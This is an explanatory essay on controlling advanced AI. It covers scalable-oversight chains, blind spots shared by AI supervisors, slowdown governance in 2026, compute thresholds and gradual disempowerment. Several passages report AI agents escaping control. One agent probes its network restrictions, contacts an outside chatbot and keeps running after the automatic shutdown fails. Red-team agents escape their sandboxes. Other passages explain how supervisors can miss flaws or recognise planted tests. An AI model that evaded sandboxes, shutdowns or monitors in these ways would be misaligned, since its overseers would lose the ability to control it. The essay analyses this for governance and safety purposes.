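A supervisor with the same Elo rating as its opponent wins half the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins 1 game in 11. A model's rating depends on the game as well as on its general ability. For example, if hiding a flaw is harder than finding one, a supervisor can beat an opponent of the same general ability most of the time.

A chain works only if every link holds, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Take a supervisor who has to control a model 800 points above it, in a game that gives supervisors an advantage worth 400 points. Intermediate models can divide the distance into equal steps:

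| Steps | Distance per step | Success at each step | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 points | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 points | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 points | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 points | 85% | 27% |

Shorter steps are individually safer, but the chain then needs more of them, and each one can fail. Four steps work best here, and the chain still fails two times out of three. If the game gives supervisors no advantage, adding steps makes failure more likely.

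For a total gap of 400 points in general ability, Engels and colleagues estimated success rates of 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. Debate's rate is much higher mainly because a judge who guesses is right half the time. The rates generally fell further as the gap grew.

These figures come from well out-of-date models playing simplified games in which the researchers told the opponents to misbehave, so they aren't forecasts for the models of late 2026. The way the ratings changed may be more useful. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, supervisors gained more from greater general ability than their opponents did, so checking could grow faster than what had to be checked. In Backdoor Code the opponents gained more, which matters because AI companies now produce more code than almost anything else. But the stronger opponents won mainly because their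 programs worked more often, not because they hid the flaws better.

### Who supervises the supervisors

Anyone who can't check a model's work also has trouble checking its AI supervisor's work. Adding a second supervisor to watch the first raises the same problem. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, known online as roon, who wrote that staff really have no choice but to ask another copy of GPT-6 Astra to read what the first one produced. If both copies tend to miss the same kind of error, the second won't catch it in the first's work.

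Shared blind spots matter more than the number of supervisors. If three supervisors each miss 10% of flaws independently, all three miss only 1 in 1,000. But if 5% of flaws are of a kind that none of them can detect, they miss at least 50 in 1,000, and adding a hundred more supervisors with the same blind spot won't lower that minimum. Models from different developers may share fewer blind spots. They are also less likely to cooperate against the people they work for, although nobody can rule that out.

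The best reply is that people can judge a supervisor's work without redoing it. They can plant known errors and count how many the supervisor catches. Chan and colleagues propose a version of this called oversight red-teaming, in which a company directs an AI system to try to subvert the company's research and sees whether its usual safeguards detect the attempt. People can also check a random sample of the supervisor's verdicts, or have it point to the exact step it objects to, as Bob does. The series of supervisors can then end with a person or a proof checker.

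Organizations handle human experts the same way. A hospital director who can't read an X-ray can still find out how often a radiologist misses a tumour, because other evidence eventually shows which patients had one. AI companies have such evidence for many ordinary bugs, but much less for subtle sabotage or for a research result that is wrong in a way nobody has thought of. A supervisor may also perform better on planted errors than on real ones if it recognizes the planted ones as a test.

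So far, the reply depends mostly on methods that companies haven't adopted. Anthropic and others use AI to review code and monitor agents, but Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a frontier company using scalable-oversight methods such as debate in production. Simpler checks may have been enough for the agents of early 2026. METR concluded in its first Frontier Risk Report that agents couldn't hide a large rogue deployment from an active company investigation, but it expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

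Planted errors are a good test only if people can invent errors like the ones that matter. A superhuman model could make mistakes, or hide things, in ways that no person would think of. Developers would then have to rely on weaker models to design the tests, so oversight would again depend on every model in the chain being reliable. Developers could reduce this risk by holding back a stronger model until its supervisors had proved reliable on the current one, but only if they were willing to wait while competitors went ahead.

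## Whether anyone can slow development in time

A company that holds back a stronger model until its supervisors have proved reliable gives its competitors time to catch up. Someone therefore has to be able to make that company, or every company, wait. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) asks who could do this. It distinguishes technical control, which is whether people have the means to stop a system, from institutional control, which is whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to stop it. Technical control is of little use if the only person allowed to stop the system learns of the problem too late.

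### Three tests

Rosenbacke and colleagues want every AI developer to answer three questions in public:

- Who inside the organization can stop a training run or a release, and who answers for going ahead?
- Who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

A proper answer to whether anyone can slow development in time includes a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a way to stop development that people have used or tested. Readers would prefer "we have not yet stopped anything" to a description of a process.

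Companies can stop their own work, as OpenAI did in September 2026. It is less clear who below the chief executive could do so. On a Toyota assembly line, any worker can pull a cord that stops the factory, and nobody may punish them for it. Rosenbacke and colleagues want similar protection for a junior researcher who objects to a training run.

But authority doesn't help people who don't know there is anything to stop. In May 2026, OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorized traffic from the agents involved in the Hugging Face break-in. Even with full access, they understood its wider significance only after an audit in July, about two months later.

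### What bank supervisors have that evaluators lack

Amodei models his embedded evaluators on bank supervisors. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that bank supervision works because of three things his plan leaves out. The bank doesn't pay its supervisor. The supervisor can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and everyone knows the next step in advance. And if the bank ignores the supervisor, the supervisor can take action such as freezing a product or blocking a dividend, whereas an evaluator who can only look and publish is closer to an auditor.

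Bank supervisors weren't always this strong. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, through which the city's banks settled payments, examined its members when rumours spread. It published its findings and suspended or expelled banks that failed the examination. Laws later replaced this arrangement. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that AI companies could likewise begin with a contract that lets an outsider stop certain actions, such as training with more than a stated amount of computing power, while legislators work on a law.

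The comparison is encouraging, but it probably makes the first step look too easy. A bank that the clearing house expelled lost a service it needed every day, and its competitors had good reason to police it, because a panic at one bank could spread to theirs. An AI company can train models without its competitors' cooperation. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers make supervision a condition of doing business, which would give expulsion some force. They also admit that a contract binds least when it matters most, because a company facing a costly stop can withdraw. (Three of the four work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend.)

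Legal powers don't guarantee a timely stop either. The Swiss regulator had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse, used many of them and expressed concerns for years. It never used its strongest powers, and in 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend.

The US government has already shown that it can interrupt the use of a frontier model. According to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026), the June 12 order that took two Anthropic models offline required an export licence for any foreign person to use them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed it. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a "trusted partner", which CNN identified as Amazon, had told the government of a way around one model's safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was. The Commerce Department lifted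 the controls 18 days after the order, and neither side explained what technical changes had satisfied the department.

The episode shows that officials can act within days when they already have the legal power. But an export licence controls who may use a model and doesn't stop a company from training the next one.

### Two clocks

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a way to test whether there is enough time. They want companies to publish, for each new generation of models, how long it took to build and how long an independent team took to complete a review whose contents the team had set in advance.

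Suppose a company finishes a new model every 60 days and each review takes 90 days. A single review team would fall further behind with every model. Two teams working in parallel would avoid a backlog, but each review would still end 30 days after the company had finished the next model. Hiring more reviewers would shorten that delay only if they could split a single review between them.

A review can be useful even if it is slower than training, and Rosenbacke and colleagues treat the comparison of their speeds only as a warning sign. They care more about *review debt*, the important questions about one model that remain open when the company begins the next step. A company should publish in advance what it must settle before that step. Somebody still has to judge whether it has done so, so the rule moves discretion to an earlier, calmer moment but doesn't remove it.

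### Acting before the evidence is clear

The philosopher David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people learn what a technology does only once it has become hard to change, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. In AI, financial commitments alone make change harder. Anthropic entered computing deals worth up to an estimated $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many with multi-year commitments.

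The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a related *evidence dilemma*. Policymakers who act on early, weak evidence may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, the harm may occur before they are ready. This dilemma is about how sure policymakers should be before they try to change a technology, whereas Collingridge's is about how hard the technology becomes to change.

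Suppose regulators need nine months to put a rule into force, and a danger becomes unmistakable six months before it does serious harm. If they wait for unmistakable evidence, the rule comes three months late. If they act on the first ambiguous signs, the rule comes in time, but perhaps four out of five of those signs are false alarms. If they could act within a month, they could wait for the better evidence and still have five months to spare. Much of the dilemma therefore comes from slow institutions rather than from AI itself, though even fast institutions could not respond in time to a danger that gives no clear warning.

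Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can easily reverse. A short pause in training is fairly easy to reverse, but publishing a model's parameters is not. Stock exchanges follow similar advice when they halt trading after prices fall by an amount they chose beforehand, so nobody has to debate the threshold during a crash.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI first slowed down in the summer, after the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that its Astra model might reach the company's highest category of hacking ability. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that besides the two-week training pause, the company kept its largest planned training run on hold. Anthropic, by contrast, said it wouldn't need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic had promised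 to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them, but it dropped that promise in February, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

The September pause began with a search exercise on September 20, when an OpenAI agent that was supposed to work offline couldn't find what it was looking for and started probing its network restrictions. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* describes how it reached an outside chatbot, tested it with a simple question about France, and sent 18 requests for help with its task. The automatic shutdown failed, and staff ended the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert.

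OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed on October 1, after 11 days by its own count. OpenAI appears to have counted from the incident. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) says the company decided to pause just after a disclosure on Friday, September 25, so most of the work may have stopped for less than a week.

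OpenAI used the pause to set teams of agents to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet. The company says it fixed the flaws before resuming training. Outsiders did not learn that training had resumed until October 23, when The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) and others reported it. METR and Redwood Research had separately found weaknesses in an earlier review, and had not verified OpenAI's fixes for them.

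Amodei told investors and the public that Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, was not a response to any incident, and that Anthropic would extend it if safety work hadn't progressed enough by January. But smaller-scale research continues, which makes up for part of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors in its October prospectus.

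New models kept coming out meanwhile:

| 2026 | What slowed | What came out |
|---|---|---|
| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI's most advanced training | Claude Opus 5.5 and two cheaper GPT-6 models |
| Mid-October to November 18 | Rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, halted on September 28 | Four Gemini 4 models from Google; Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| November to January | Anthropic's next pretraining run | |

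Riley's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded the same day, September 22, with two models of its own. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as "a major step up from Opus 5" and as the company's first release since it called for pacing the frontier.

These releases don't prove that the pauses were fake, because a model released in September finished its main training earlier. A pause in training shows up in products months later, if at all, so customers and competitors can't easily tell whether a company has slowed down.

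The pauses show that a company can stop valuable work within hours or days and make good use of the time. But OpenAI's problem in September was unusually easy to deal with, because engineers could find the gap in the network, close it and test the repair. If a company suspects that a model's goals are wrong but can't find the fault, it has no obvious point at which to resume work, and no leading company is yet known to have stopped for long in that position.

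Short delays also cost less than they might seem to. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. Tech Trenches notes that some of the rise came from index funds, which had to buy the stock that day, but investors evidently didn't expect a six-week delay to ruin the company, though a six-month delay might do more harm.

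### Slowing down together

Each company can slow its own work but not its competitors'. In September, Altman told OpenAI's staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with other companies. Siddiqui expected agreement to be difficult (*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, 2026). The difficulty depends on what the companies want.

Suppose that two companies each value the outcomes as follows:

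| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 2 or 4 | 1 |

A company that mainly fears an accident gets 3 if both it and its rival slow down, but only 2 if it races while the rival slows down. If it thinks the rival will slow down with probability $q$, slowing is worth $3q$ and racing is worth $2q + (1 - q) = 1 + q$. It should slow down whenever $q$ is above one half, so two such companies need only enough evidence that the other will probably slow down too.

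A company that mainly wants to win gets 4 points from racing alone. Racing is then worth $4q + (1 - q) = 1 + 3q$, which is always more than the $3q$ it gets from slowing down, however much it trusts its rival to slow down too. Only a penalty of more than 1 point for racing would change its decision.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that the stops in their contract take effect only once a set number of companies have signed, as a treaty does with countries. No company would then have to stop first, which should be enough for the fearful companies. The others would sign and then cheat if they could. Public statements don't reveal which kind a company is, since both kinds would say they are willing to slow down if everyone else does.

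### China's place in the argument

Amodei says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If American companies had to wait 90 days with each new generation, and did no other work in the meantime, two waits would use up a six-month lead and four would use up a twelve-month lead.

This budget assumes that Chinese developers keep their pace when the Americans slow down. Mowshowitz thinks America's lead is larger than Amodei does, and he especially doubts that China would go on to push the frontier itself. Catching up is easier than leading, because the follower knows what works. If Chinese progress depends partly on American progress, an American slowdown also slows China, and the lead lasts longer than calculated.

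People also disagree about how much losing a lead would matter. ChinAI's article *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* questions the assumption that if China's models come close to America's, China will also win at putting them to use in its economy and military. Narayanan similarly thinks that using AI well matters more than inventing it first.

People who want to slow down and still stay ahead of China mainly propose limiting its access to chips. Testifying to a Senate committee about US policy on AI exports, Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra (2025) said that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. If tighter controls lengthened the lead from nine months to fifteen, American companies could spend the extra six months on safety, but nothing would oblige them to. Controls may also make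 China less willing to agree to a joint slowdown, particularly since its state media already describe American calls to pace AI development as a way to hold the country back. Amodei wants to pursue coordination with China while keeping the controls.

Open-weight models limit what even a joint slowdown could achieve. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that once a developer publishes a model's parameters, there is no single company for a supervisor to work in. Suppose open models reach a dangerous level of hacking ability nine months after the best closed ones. Delaying the closed models by six weeks then gives everyone else at most about six more weeks to prepare, and once the open models are released, nobody can recall the ability. An authority that wants to block such a model must therefore act before publication, and for models from Chinese companies, the authority best placed to do so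 is in Beijing.

### Verifying a slowdown abroad

METR needed 11 weeks inside Anthropic, with the company's help, to estimate how fast Anthropic's models were improving, and still considered a wide range of answers possible. A foreign inspector would have less access and more reason to suspect deception. If a slowdown treaty simply limited "the rate of progress", neither side could tell whether the other was obeying it.

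A better treaty would limit something that inspectors can count. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. This didn't require trust, because a missile is a large object in a particular place. The AI equivalent would be big clusters of chips, which take up whole buildings and use a lot of electricity.

Amodei supports three relevant bills in Congress: the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security Acts. As introduced in 2025, the Chip Security Act would require advanced chips sold abroad to have a way to verify their location. Location records could help inspectors notice undeclared data centres, but they would cover only chips made after the rule took effect.

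Inspectors could know where chips are without knowing what they are used for. A data centre that serves customers by day could run experiments at night. Inspectors would need records of how companies use their chips, which both governments and companies regard as secret. The use matters because METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, while Tadepalli attributes much of it to compute for research. A limit on large training runs would be the easiest to verify, but it could still miss a good part of the progress. A treaty could probably prevent the largest training runs, but slowing down AI research in general would be much harder.

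Countries can start with a less demanding step, such as sharing information about AI dangers. President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to do this in September, according to Condon, and Amodei welcomed the incident-reporting hotline that came out of their meeting. A hotline requires little trust because each side decides what to report. But people can only report incidents they have noticed, and OpenAI would have had little to report about its agents in May.

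### The speed of law

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. The comparison fits Congress but slightly overstates how slow the Commerce Department is.

At the start of December 2026, none of the main American proposals had become law. The Casar–Sanders ban had been before Congress since September. Amodei's five principles were an outline for a law, and OpenAI's essay named no one to enforce its limits. According to Parekh, Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive bill for the new Congress, in which their party will control both houses from January, and some senators want a special committee on AI. To enact the bill, Democrats would need the president's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

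States can act before the federal government does. California passed a safety law for frontier developers in 2025, and Amodei wants any federal law to let states go further. But the California law mainly requires companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it doesn't set up an authority that can stop a training run.

In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 is a sensible place to try because it includes both the United States and China. Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated that these principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international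 agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A parliamentary committee had called for such a bill in September, but slow talks on the compact may delay it.

AI companies release new models faster than governments write rules for them. Anthropic released major models on September 22 and November 9, seven weeks apart. Suppose Congress passes a law at the end of 2027 and an agency takes another year to write the rules. If AI keeps improving at twice its earlier rate, the two years before the rules take effect will bring as much progress as four years did before. A law that listed the dangerous abilities of 2026 would be badly out of date.

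Legislators can avoid some of this by giving an agency the power to act and letting it work out the details. The June order came within days of the models' launch because the Commerce Department already had authority over exports. The order also showed why such powers worry companies. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Altman complained at the time that he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers". Amodei wants a defined procedure so that officials can't make arbitrary decisions in secret. Writing that procedure takes time, so Congress would have to start before it knows exactly which danger the power is for. President Trump told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

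## What control means when many technologies shape the outcome

The proposals for slowing AI would give somebody the power to stop a company, a model or a training run. Even if every stop worked, the result could still be a world that nobody chose, because the outcome depends on what many companies and governments do with many technologies at once.

### Three levels of control

*Operator control* is control over a single system. The research-group leader has it if she can notice, understand and stop what her agent is doing. *Societal control of a technology* is a society's ability to influence which versions of it people build and how they use them. *Control of the outcome* is people's ability to influence what many technologies and actors produce together.

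A driver controls her car, and governments have some control over car technology through safety rules, fuel standards and driving tests. But nobody decided that people in many American suburbs should have to drive to buy bread. That came from cars together with cheap land, motorways, home loans and millions of separate decisions about where to live, so making cars easier to control wouldn't have changed it.

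The same can happen with AI. Suppose ten law firms in a town each use AI for the work that trainees used to do. The AI follows instructions, the firms check its work, and any firm can switch it off. Training a young lawyer now costs a firm $100,000 more than leaving the work to AI. An experienced lawyer who can tell when the AI is wrong is worth $500,000 to whichever firm employs her. But she may go to any of the ten, so the firm that trains her can expect only a tenth of that, or $50,000. Every firm therefore stops training, even though an experienced lawyer is worth five times what it costs to train her. When the last experienced lawyers retire, nobody in the town can check the AI's work.

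No firm ever lost control of its AI. Supervising its AI better wouldn't have let any firm change the result, and a firm that was the only one to keep training lawyers would have lost $50,000 on each. The firms could have solved the problem by paying into a common training fund, but that would have required someone who foresaw the problem and had authority over all ten firms.

Operator control can also fail while other forms of control remain. OpenAI lost control of several agents in 2026, but society could still regulate the company.

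### Six routes to more capable AI

Societies find it hard to control the direction of AI partly because developers can make it more capable in at least six ways:

- train a larger model on more data, which takes more computing power;
- use reinforcement learning after the main training, which rewards the model for successful attempts at tasks;
- let a finished model compute for longer before it answers;
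- find better algorithms or better data, so that the same computing power produces a better model;
- train a model on the output of a stronger one, which researchers call *distillation*;
- have many copies of a model work together as a team of agents.

Developers can switch from one way of improving AI to another. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI used less computing power to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on improving a smaller model after its main training. Distillation can reduce the computing power needed even further. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from, with only 3% of the computing power used to train that model.

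A developer can also improve a model's results without changing the model. Suppose a model solves a type of problem 20% of the time. If ten copies try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 89\%$. Running more copies helps only if someone can recognize the correct answer, so it works best in areas such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. The capacity for such work is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Publications* page lists a November 2026 finding that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw chip capacity had grown only 2.6-fold.

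A regulator who tracks only one source of AI progress will miss progress from the others. Many proposed rules depend on the amount of computation used in training, because officials can measure it and developers can estimate it before they start. But Anthropic's progress sped up even though its training compute did not grow any faster.

### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

Suppose that a law covers models whose training takes at least $10^{26}$ operations, and that a dangerous ability needs exactly that much today. If the computation needed for a fixed ability falls by a factor of $r$ every year, then after $t$ years a developer needs

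$$C(t) = \frac{C(0)}{r^t}$$

operations. If $r$ is 3, the ability needs $10^{26}/9 \approx 1.1 \times 10^{25}$ operations after two years. The law no longer covers a model with this ability, though the model is just as dangerous as before.

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 estimate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example of what it means for inspectors. A training run that needed 10,000 chips in 2022 needed about 1,000 of the same chips in 2024. Computing power also gets about 1.3 times cheaper every year, so the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of about 3.9 a year. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million today will cost $6.6 million in two years.

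SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, points out in *d/acc* (2025) that the Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained a model of leading quality for only $6 million.

The current rate of decline is probably faster than threefold, but nobody knows it precisely. In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI put his best guess at about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates only 1.6-fold when data and model size stay the same. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at how cheaply developers can match an ability that another model already has. For an ability that needs $10^{26}$ operations today, these rates imply:

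| Estimate | Yearly fall | Operations needed after two years | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | $3.9 \times 10^{25}$ | 4.9 years |
| 2024 estimate | 3-fold | $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ | 2.1 years |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | $1.0 \times 10^{24}$ | 1 year |
| MIRI | 60-fold | $2.8 \times 10^{22}$ | 7 months |

The estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things. Gundlach, for example, leaves out gains from better data, which Ho thinks account for much of the progress.

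Thresholds may last longer than the table suggests. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 may have come from two changes whose savings grow with the amount of computation used. The move from an older type of network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, made training 6.3 times as efficient at $10^{15}$ operations but 26 times as efficient at 30 times that scale. If this pattern holds generally, small groups gain less from better algorithms than the largest companies do. A limit on the largest training runs might then also slow the progress that makes the limit obsolete. But the experiments were tiny, and the conclusion about large models extrapolates from them by five orders of magnitude.

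Governments could keep lowering the threshold for monitoring chips. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), who works at MIRI, warns that they would have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips until monitoring became infeasible. If a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a dangerous model, inspectors could do very little. Barnett concludes that holding AI back for more than a few months would probably also require restrictions on research that makes training more efficient. Governments might have to track researchers and regularly interview them about their work, which would be far more intrusive than counting chips.

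OpenAI wants shared standards to "accommodate different technical approaches". A standard based on what a model can do would cover all six routes. But it would require reliable measurements of ability, which METR already finds difficult and which can't be made until the model exists. Outsiders can't even verify the perplexity scores OpenAI has published, since they come from the company's own code, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes.

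A rule with several triggers would be harder to avoid than a rule with only one. It could require a full examination of a model if its training exceeded a computation limit, if it scored above a set level on certain tests, or if the developer ran more than a certain number of copies as a team. The computation limit would then serve as an early warning, and it would matter less that it goes out of date.

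### Many inventions at once

Even a rule that covered every route to more capable AI wouldn't cover the other technologies that AI helps invent. Forethought, a research nonprofit, argues in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI that could replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade.

Forethought imagines the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. The United States starts to build an atomic bomb in October 1926 and drops one on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

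Forethought uses the term *grand challenges* for developments that force people to make important, hard-to-reverse decisions. Its examples include new biological weapons, drone swarms, a seizure of power by whoever controls superintelligence, claims to resources in space, and the question of whether digital beings have rights.

Suppose that a century normally brings 20 such challenges and that governments need three years to deal with each. On average, they are working on $20 \times 3 / 100 = 0.6$ at a time. If all 20 arrive within ten years, governments are working on six at a time, usually with the same few ministers and experts. The challenges also affect each other. A government that fears drone attacks, for instance, may want surveillance powers that make a seizure of power easier.

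A century of progress in a decade is a bold forecast. Forethought itself calculates that total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over the decade, nearly doubling every year. Slow experiments could hold progress back even if effort grew that fast. But the argument doesn't depend on the full speed-up. If the 20 challenges arrived over 30 years, governments would still be dealing with two at a time, over three times the usual number.

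Forethought also expects progress to be fastest in fields that rely on reasoning or simulation, such as computational biology. This could favour attackers, because vaccine makers have to prove that their product is safe, while someone who designs a pathogen on a computer doesn't. Attackers would still have to produce the pathogen in a laboratory, so governments could slow them down there.

People could ask superintelligent AI to solve these problems, but some of the problems will probably arrive before it does. Other solutions are possible only if people act early. For example, an agreement to share power is easier to reach while nobody knows who will end up holding it.

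### Speeding up protection

People who can't slow down every dangerous technology may still be able to change the order in which technologies arrive. *Differential technology development* means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) describes a strong version, which would delay advanced AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology while investing in safety research. Its drawback is that many countries would have to cooperate on the delays, whereas a single country can fund protective technologies on its own.

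Buterin argues for *defensive accelerationism*, or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that make defence easier than attack, without handing more power to central authorities. He has in mind defences against physical attacks, diseases, hacking and misinformation.

He imagines a pandemic in 2042 that ends within two months because buildings have good air filters and people carry devices that detect the virus. Suppose each infected person would normally infect 2.5 others. If filters halve that number, and masks and staying at home cut it by another 30%, each person infects only $2.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.7 \approx 0.9$ others, and the outbreak shrinks. Neither reduction would be enough alone, and both work even if no one knows who released the virus or whether AI helped design it.

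Buterin thinks the most compelling objection to his original proposal is that superintelligence may be only a few years away, which wouldn't leave enough time for better filters and safer software to spread around the world. In reply, he supports making those who use, offer and develop AI legally liable for the damage it does. He also suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over, which would give them a reason to secure it.

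If that weren't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips could be built to stop working unless three international bodies signed a permission every week. The permission would apply to all such chips or to none, so nobody could use it to favour particular companies. But this fallback would give a few central bodies a lot of power, which d/acc was meant to avoid. The need for it suggests that better defences can make a slowdown less necessary but can't replace the ability to impose one.

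*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) objects that defences would have to work against every kind of weapon of mass destruction. If there were five kinds and each defence had a 90% chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would be only $0.9^5 \approx 59\%$. Some technologies may also favour attackers however good the defenders are. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of an excellent protein-prediction model that can't find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker model.

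There is a more hopeful argument in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). It assumes that large organizations, which mostly defend, have the newest technology, while small groups that might attack get it $T$ years later. If technology grows at a rate $g$ per year, faster progress puts the defenders further ahead. But AI may give small groups a fraction $x$ of the technology they would otherwise still lack. The ratio of defensive to offensive capability is then

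$$\frac{s}{o} \cdot \frac{1}{(1-x)(1+g)^{-T} + x},$$

where $s$ and $o$ represent how useful technology is for defence and for offence.

Suppose $s$ and $o$ are equal and the delay is 20 years. Without help from AI, doubling the growth rate from 5% to 10% raises the ratio from 2.7 to 6.7. If AI gives small groups half of what they lack, the same doubling raises it only from 1.5 to 1.7, and it can never exceed 2, however fast technology advances. The case for acceleration therefore depends heavily on how much AI helps small groups catch up, and open-weight models probably help them a lot. The model also assumes that large organizations aren't the danger, but Buterin thinks militaries are the most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligent AI.

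### Gradual disempowerment

Defences protect people from attacks, but people could also lose their influence without anyone attacking them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this could happen even if no AI system escapes or tries to seize power, and even if each one does what its owner asks.

They start with why societies serve people's interests fairly well today. People influence governments and markets openly when they vote or choose what to buy. Governments and companies also need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. AI could weaken this dependence in three areas.

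About 60% of US economic output has long gone to pay for labour. If AI replaces workers, they lose most of the income they use to influence what companies produce. They also lose the power to threaten serious disruption by striking, because a general strike would hardly be noticeable if people did 5% of the work instead of 90%.

A state funded by taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, much as some oil-rich states do now. Soldiers and police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, which has often limited what rulers could do, and replacing them with obedient machines would remove that limit.

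Harmful ideas have needed people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology after its followers are gone.

Kulveit and colleagues think that relying on one area to protect people from trouble in another can backfire. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People can then afford food without having jobs, but they now depend on a state that no longer depends on them.

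Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to track how much influence people still have, for example by measuring AI's share of the economy and the share of major corporate decisions it makes. They also discuss taxes on AI revenue, mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, and AI delegates that represent people's interests. They expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, since the more money a limit costs companies, the harder they will try to avoid it. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping people's loss of influence.

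### Who would lose influence

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts much of this but disputes the conclusion. If AI does all the work, the income still goes to the people who own the AI systems. Heads of government and company directors would also have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were about to lose power, and they are few enough that they could probably agree to prevent it. On this view, if AI systems are aligned, a small group of people will likely hold nearly all the power. The paper estimates that this outcome and a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI are each about ten times more likely than a future in which aligned AI leaves everyone powerless.

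A defender of the original argument can reply that competition might force the powerful to give up control too, because a company whose aligned AI must keep the directors in charge may lose to one whose AI doesn't have to. This is plausible when many companies compete fiercely, but less so when a few governments can set rules for all of them.

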